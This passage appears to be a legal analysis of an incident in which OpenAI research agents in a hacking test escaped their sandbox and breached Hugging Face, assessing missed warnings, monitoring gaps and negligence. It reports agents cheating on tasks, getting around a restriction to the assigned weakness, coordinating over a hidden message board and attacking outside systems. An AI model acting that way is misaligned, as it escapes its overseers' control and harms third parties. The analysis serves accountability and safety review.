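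Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. That description is fair for 27 June, when responders understood that agents were communicating and moving through the network but let them continue. But outsiders should allow for hindsight. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a network scan may have looked normal, and the staff on call did not know what would happen two weeks later.

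The warning of 5 July was much harder to misread, and OpenAI acted on it. But it seems to have treated the event as a software flaw rather than a change in how its agents behaved. It closed the route they had used but did not prevent them from finding another or setting up a new message board. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it at the time or see why communication between agents mattered.

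The public record therefore supports the claim that OpenAI missed important warnings. The stronger claim, that people with authority understood the danger and ignored it, is still an allegation. The most useful evidence for settling it would be the responders' notes from 27 June and records of who approved the restart and what they had read. An investigator could also mix these alerts with others from uneventful weeks, show them to security engineers who do not know the case, and ask which tests they would have stopped.

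The other incidents in the complaint may or may not have been warnings, depending on when OpenAI learned of them. For example, California says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew this in June, it was a serious precursor incident, but if OpenAI found out in August, it could not have served as a warning, although the delay would be further evidence of weak monitoring. Timing matters in the same way for the more than 80 losses of control, so a useful list would show when each one occurred and when OpenAI discovered it.

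### Precautions that OpenAI could have taken

The most important missing precaution was probably chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. The agents discussed their cheating openly in this reasoning. OpenAI already monitored internal coding agents this way but had paid less attention to research tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

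OpenAI therefore can't argue that the technique was unknown. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's estimate of the monitoring's benefit may be too favourable, because it expanded the monitoring system after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A fairer test would run the June version on the July transcripts. If anyone proposed before July that OpenAI extend the monitoring to research tests, the proposal and the reply would show whether it had a good reason to wait.

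Another possible precaution was to remove tasks from the test that might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks may be impossible. Removing the suspect tasks would have taken little work, but a developer that removes every task its models fail can no longer see them improve. Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner depends on when its staff learned of the estimate and whether they had seen that impossible tasks encouraged cheating.

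In experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking altogether, because they would have defeated the purpose of the test, but it is less clear why OpenAI could not have kept instructions to stay within bounds. Such instructions might not have been enough on their own, since the agents were already instructed to use only the assigned weakness and went to great lengths to get around that restriction.

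Removing safeguards also makes the remaining ones more important. OpenAI's test environment depended heavily on a server shared by all the agents, which let them communicate and gave them a way out. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the server, and later removed it from the environment. This shows that OpenAI could disconnect the server quickly, but not what the tests lost without it.

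The case for keeping ExploitGym switched off was stronger after the events of 5 July. Suppose, with invented figures, that a further two-week pause would have cost $5 million and cut the chance of a serious escape from 10% to 4%. Under Hand's formula, the pause would have been worthwhile if such an escape would cause more than about $83 million of harm. An estimate OpenAI made at the time would be the best evidence of how large it thought the danger was.

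### What OpenAI had promised

The complaint says that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to prevent its models from breaking out. If OpenAI promised that its sandboxes would contain its models, it promised a result, and the escape alone shows that it broke the promise. The promise of monitoring concerns conduct, so outsiders have to ask what monitoring OpenAI did.

OpenAI's own report makes it hard to call its oversight of the tests constant. The report describes automated alerts on the research network, so the tests had some monitoring, but it says that chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on coding agents. It also says that from 8 to 19 July no alert led staff to the agents' new message board or their access to the internet.

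The wording still matters because a statement about models in ChatGPT would not cover a research model in an internal test, and a statement that OpenAI "aims" to monitor its models commits it to very little. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but the public cannot check this without seeing them. A court would need to compare the dated statements and policies with records of which tests OpenAI was monitoring on those dates.

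### Would more care have prevented the attack?

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is most directly connected to the harm, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests that began after it. If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym off, that attack would not have happened. But a careful developer might also have restarted the tests, perhaps a week later with slightly better controls, and the agents might have escaped then.

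The effect of stopping the test on 27 June is harder to judge, because OpenAI would still have had to recognise the agents' cooperation as a danger before the next round. A response in May might have done more. OpenAI found that the research model had learned during training to look for unintended tools and improvised ways of communicating, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this. If staff had corrected the training when they first saw the message board, the July agents might have been less likely to build one, though nobody can be sure without retraining the model.

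A claimant relying on the missing monitoring would have to show that it would have detected the agents, that staff would have stopped them, and that they would have done so in time. Suppose there is a 90% chance of detection, a 60% chance that staff would have stopped the agents once detected, and a 95% chance that they would have been in time if they did. The chance of all three is then 51%, just enough to make it more likely than not that monitoring would have prevented the attack. If the chance that staff would have stopped the detected agents is only 50%, the total falls to 43% and the claimant fails on this evidence.

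The evidence on the second step is mixed. Staff let the agents continue on 27 June, but they took the server offline on 5 July. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI's systems detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If staff had received an alert a day before the breach in July, a two-hour delay would not have mattered, but a decision that no action was necessary would have.

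Hugging Face's own weaknesses also contributed. The agents used two flaws in its software and credentials that its users had exposed. This does not excuse OpenAI, whose agents went looking for such weaknesses. But if Hugging Face sued for negligence and a court found it careless too, it might have to bear part of the loss, as the barge's owner did in Hand's case.

Investigators could answer some of these questions by rerunning the tests with and without the product instructions, the impossible tasks and the shared server, and counting how often agents attacked outside systems. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says it has kept copies in restricted storage, so a court or an agency with the necessary powers could still order the experiment.
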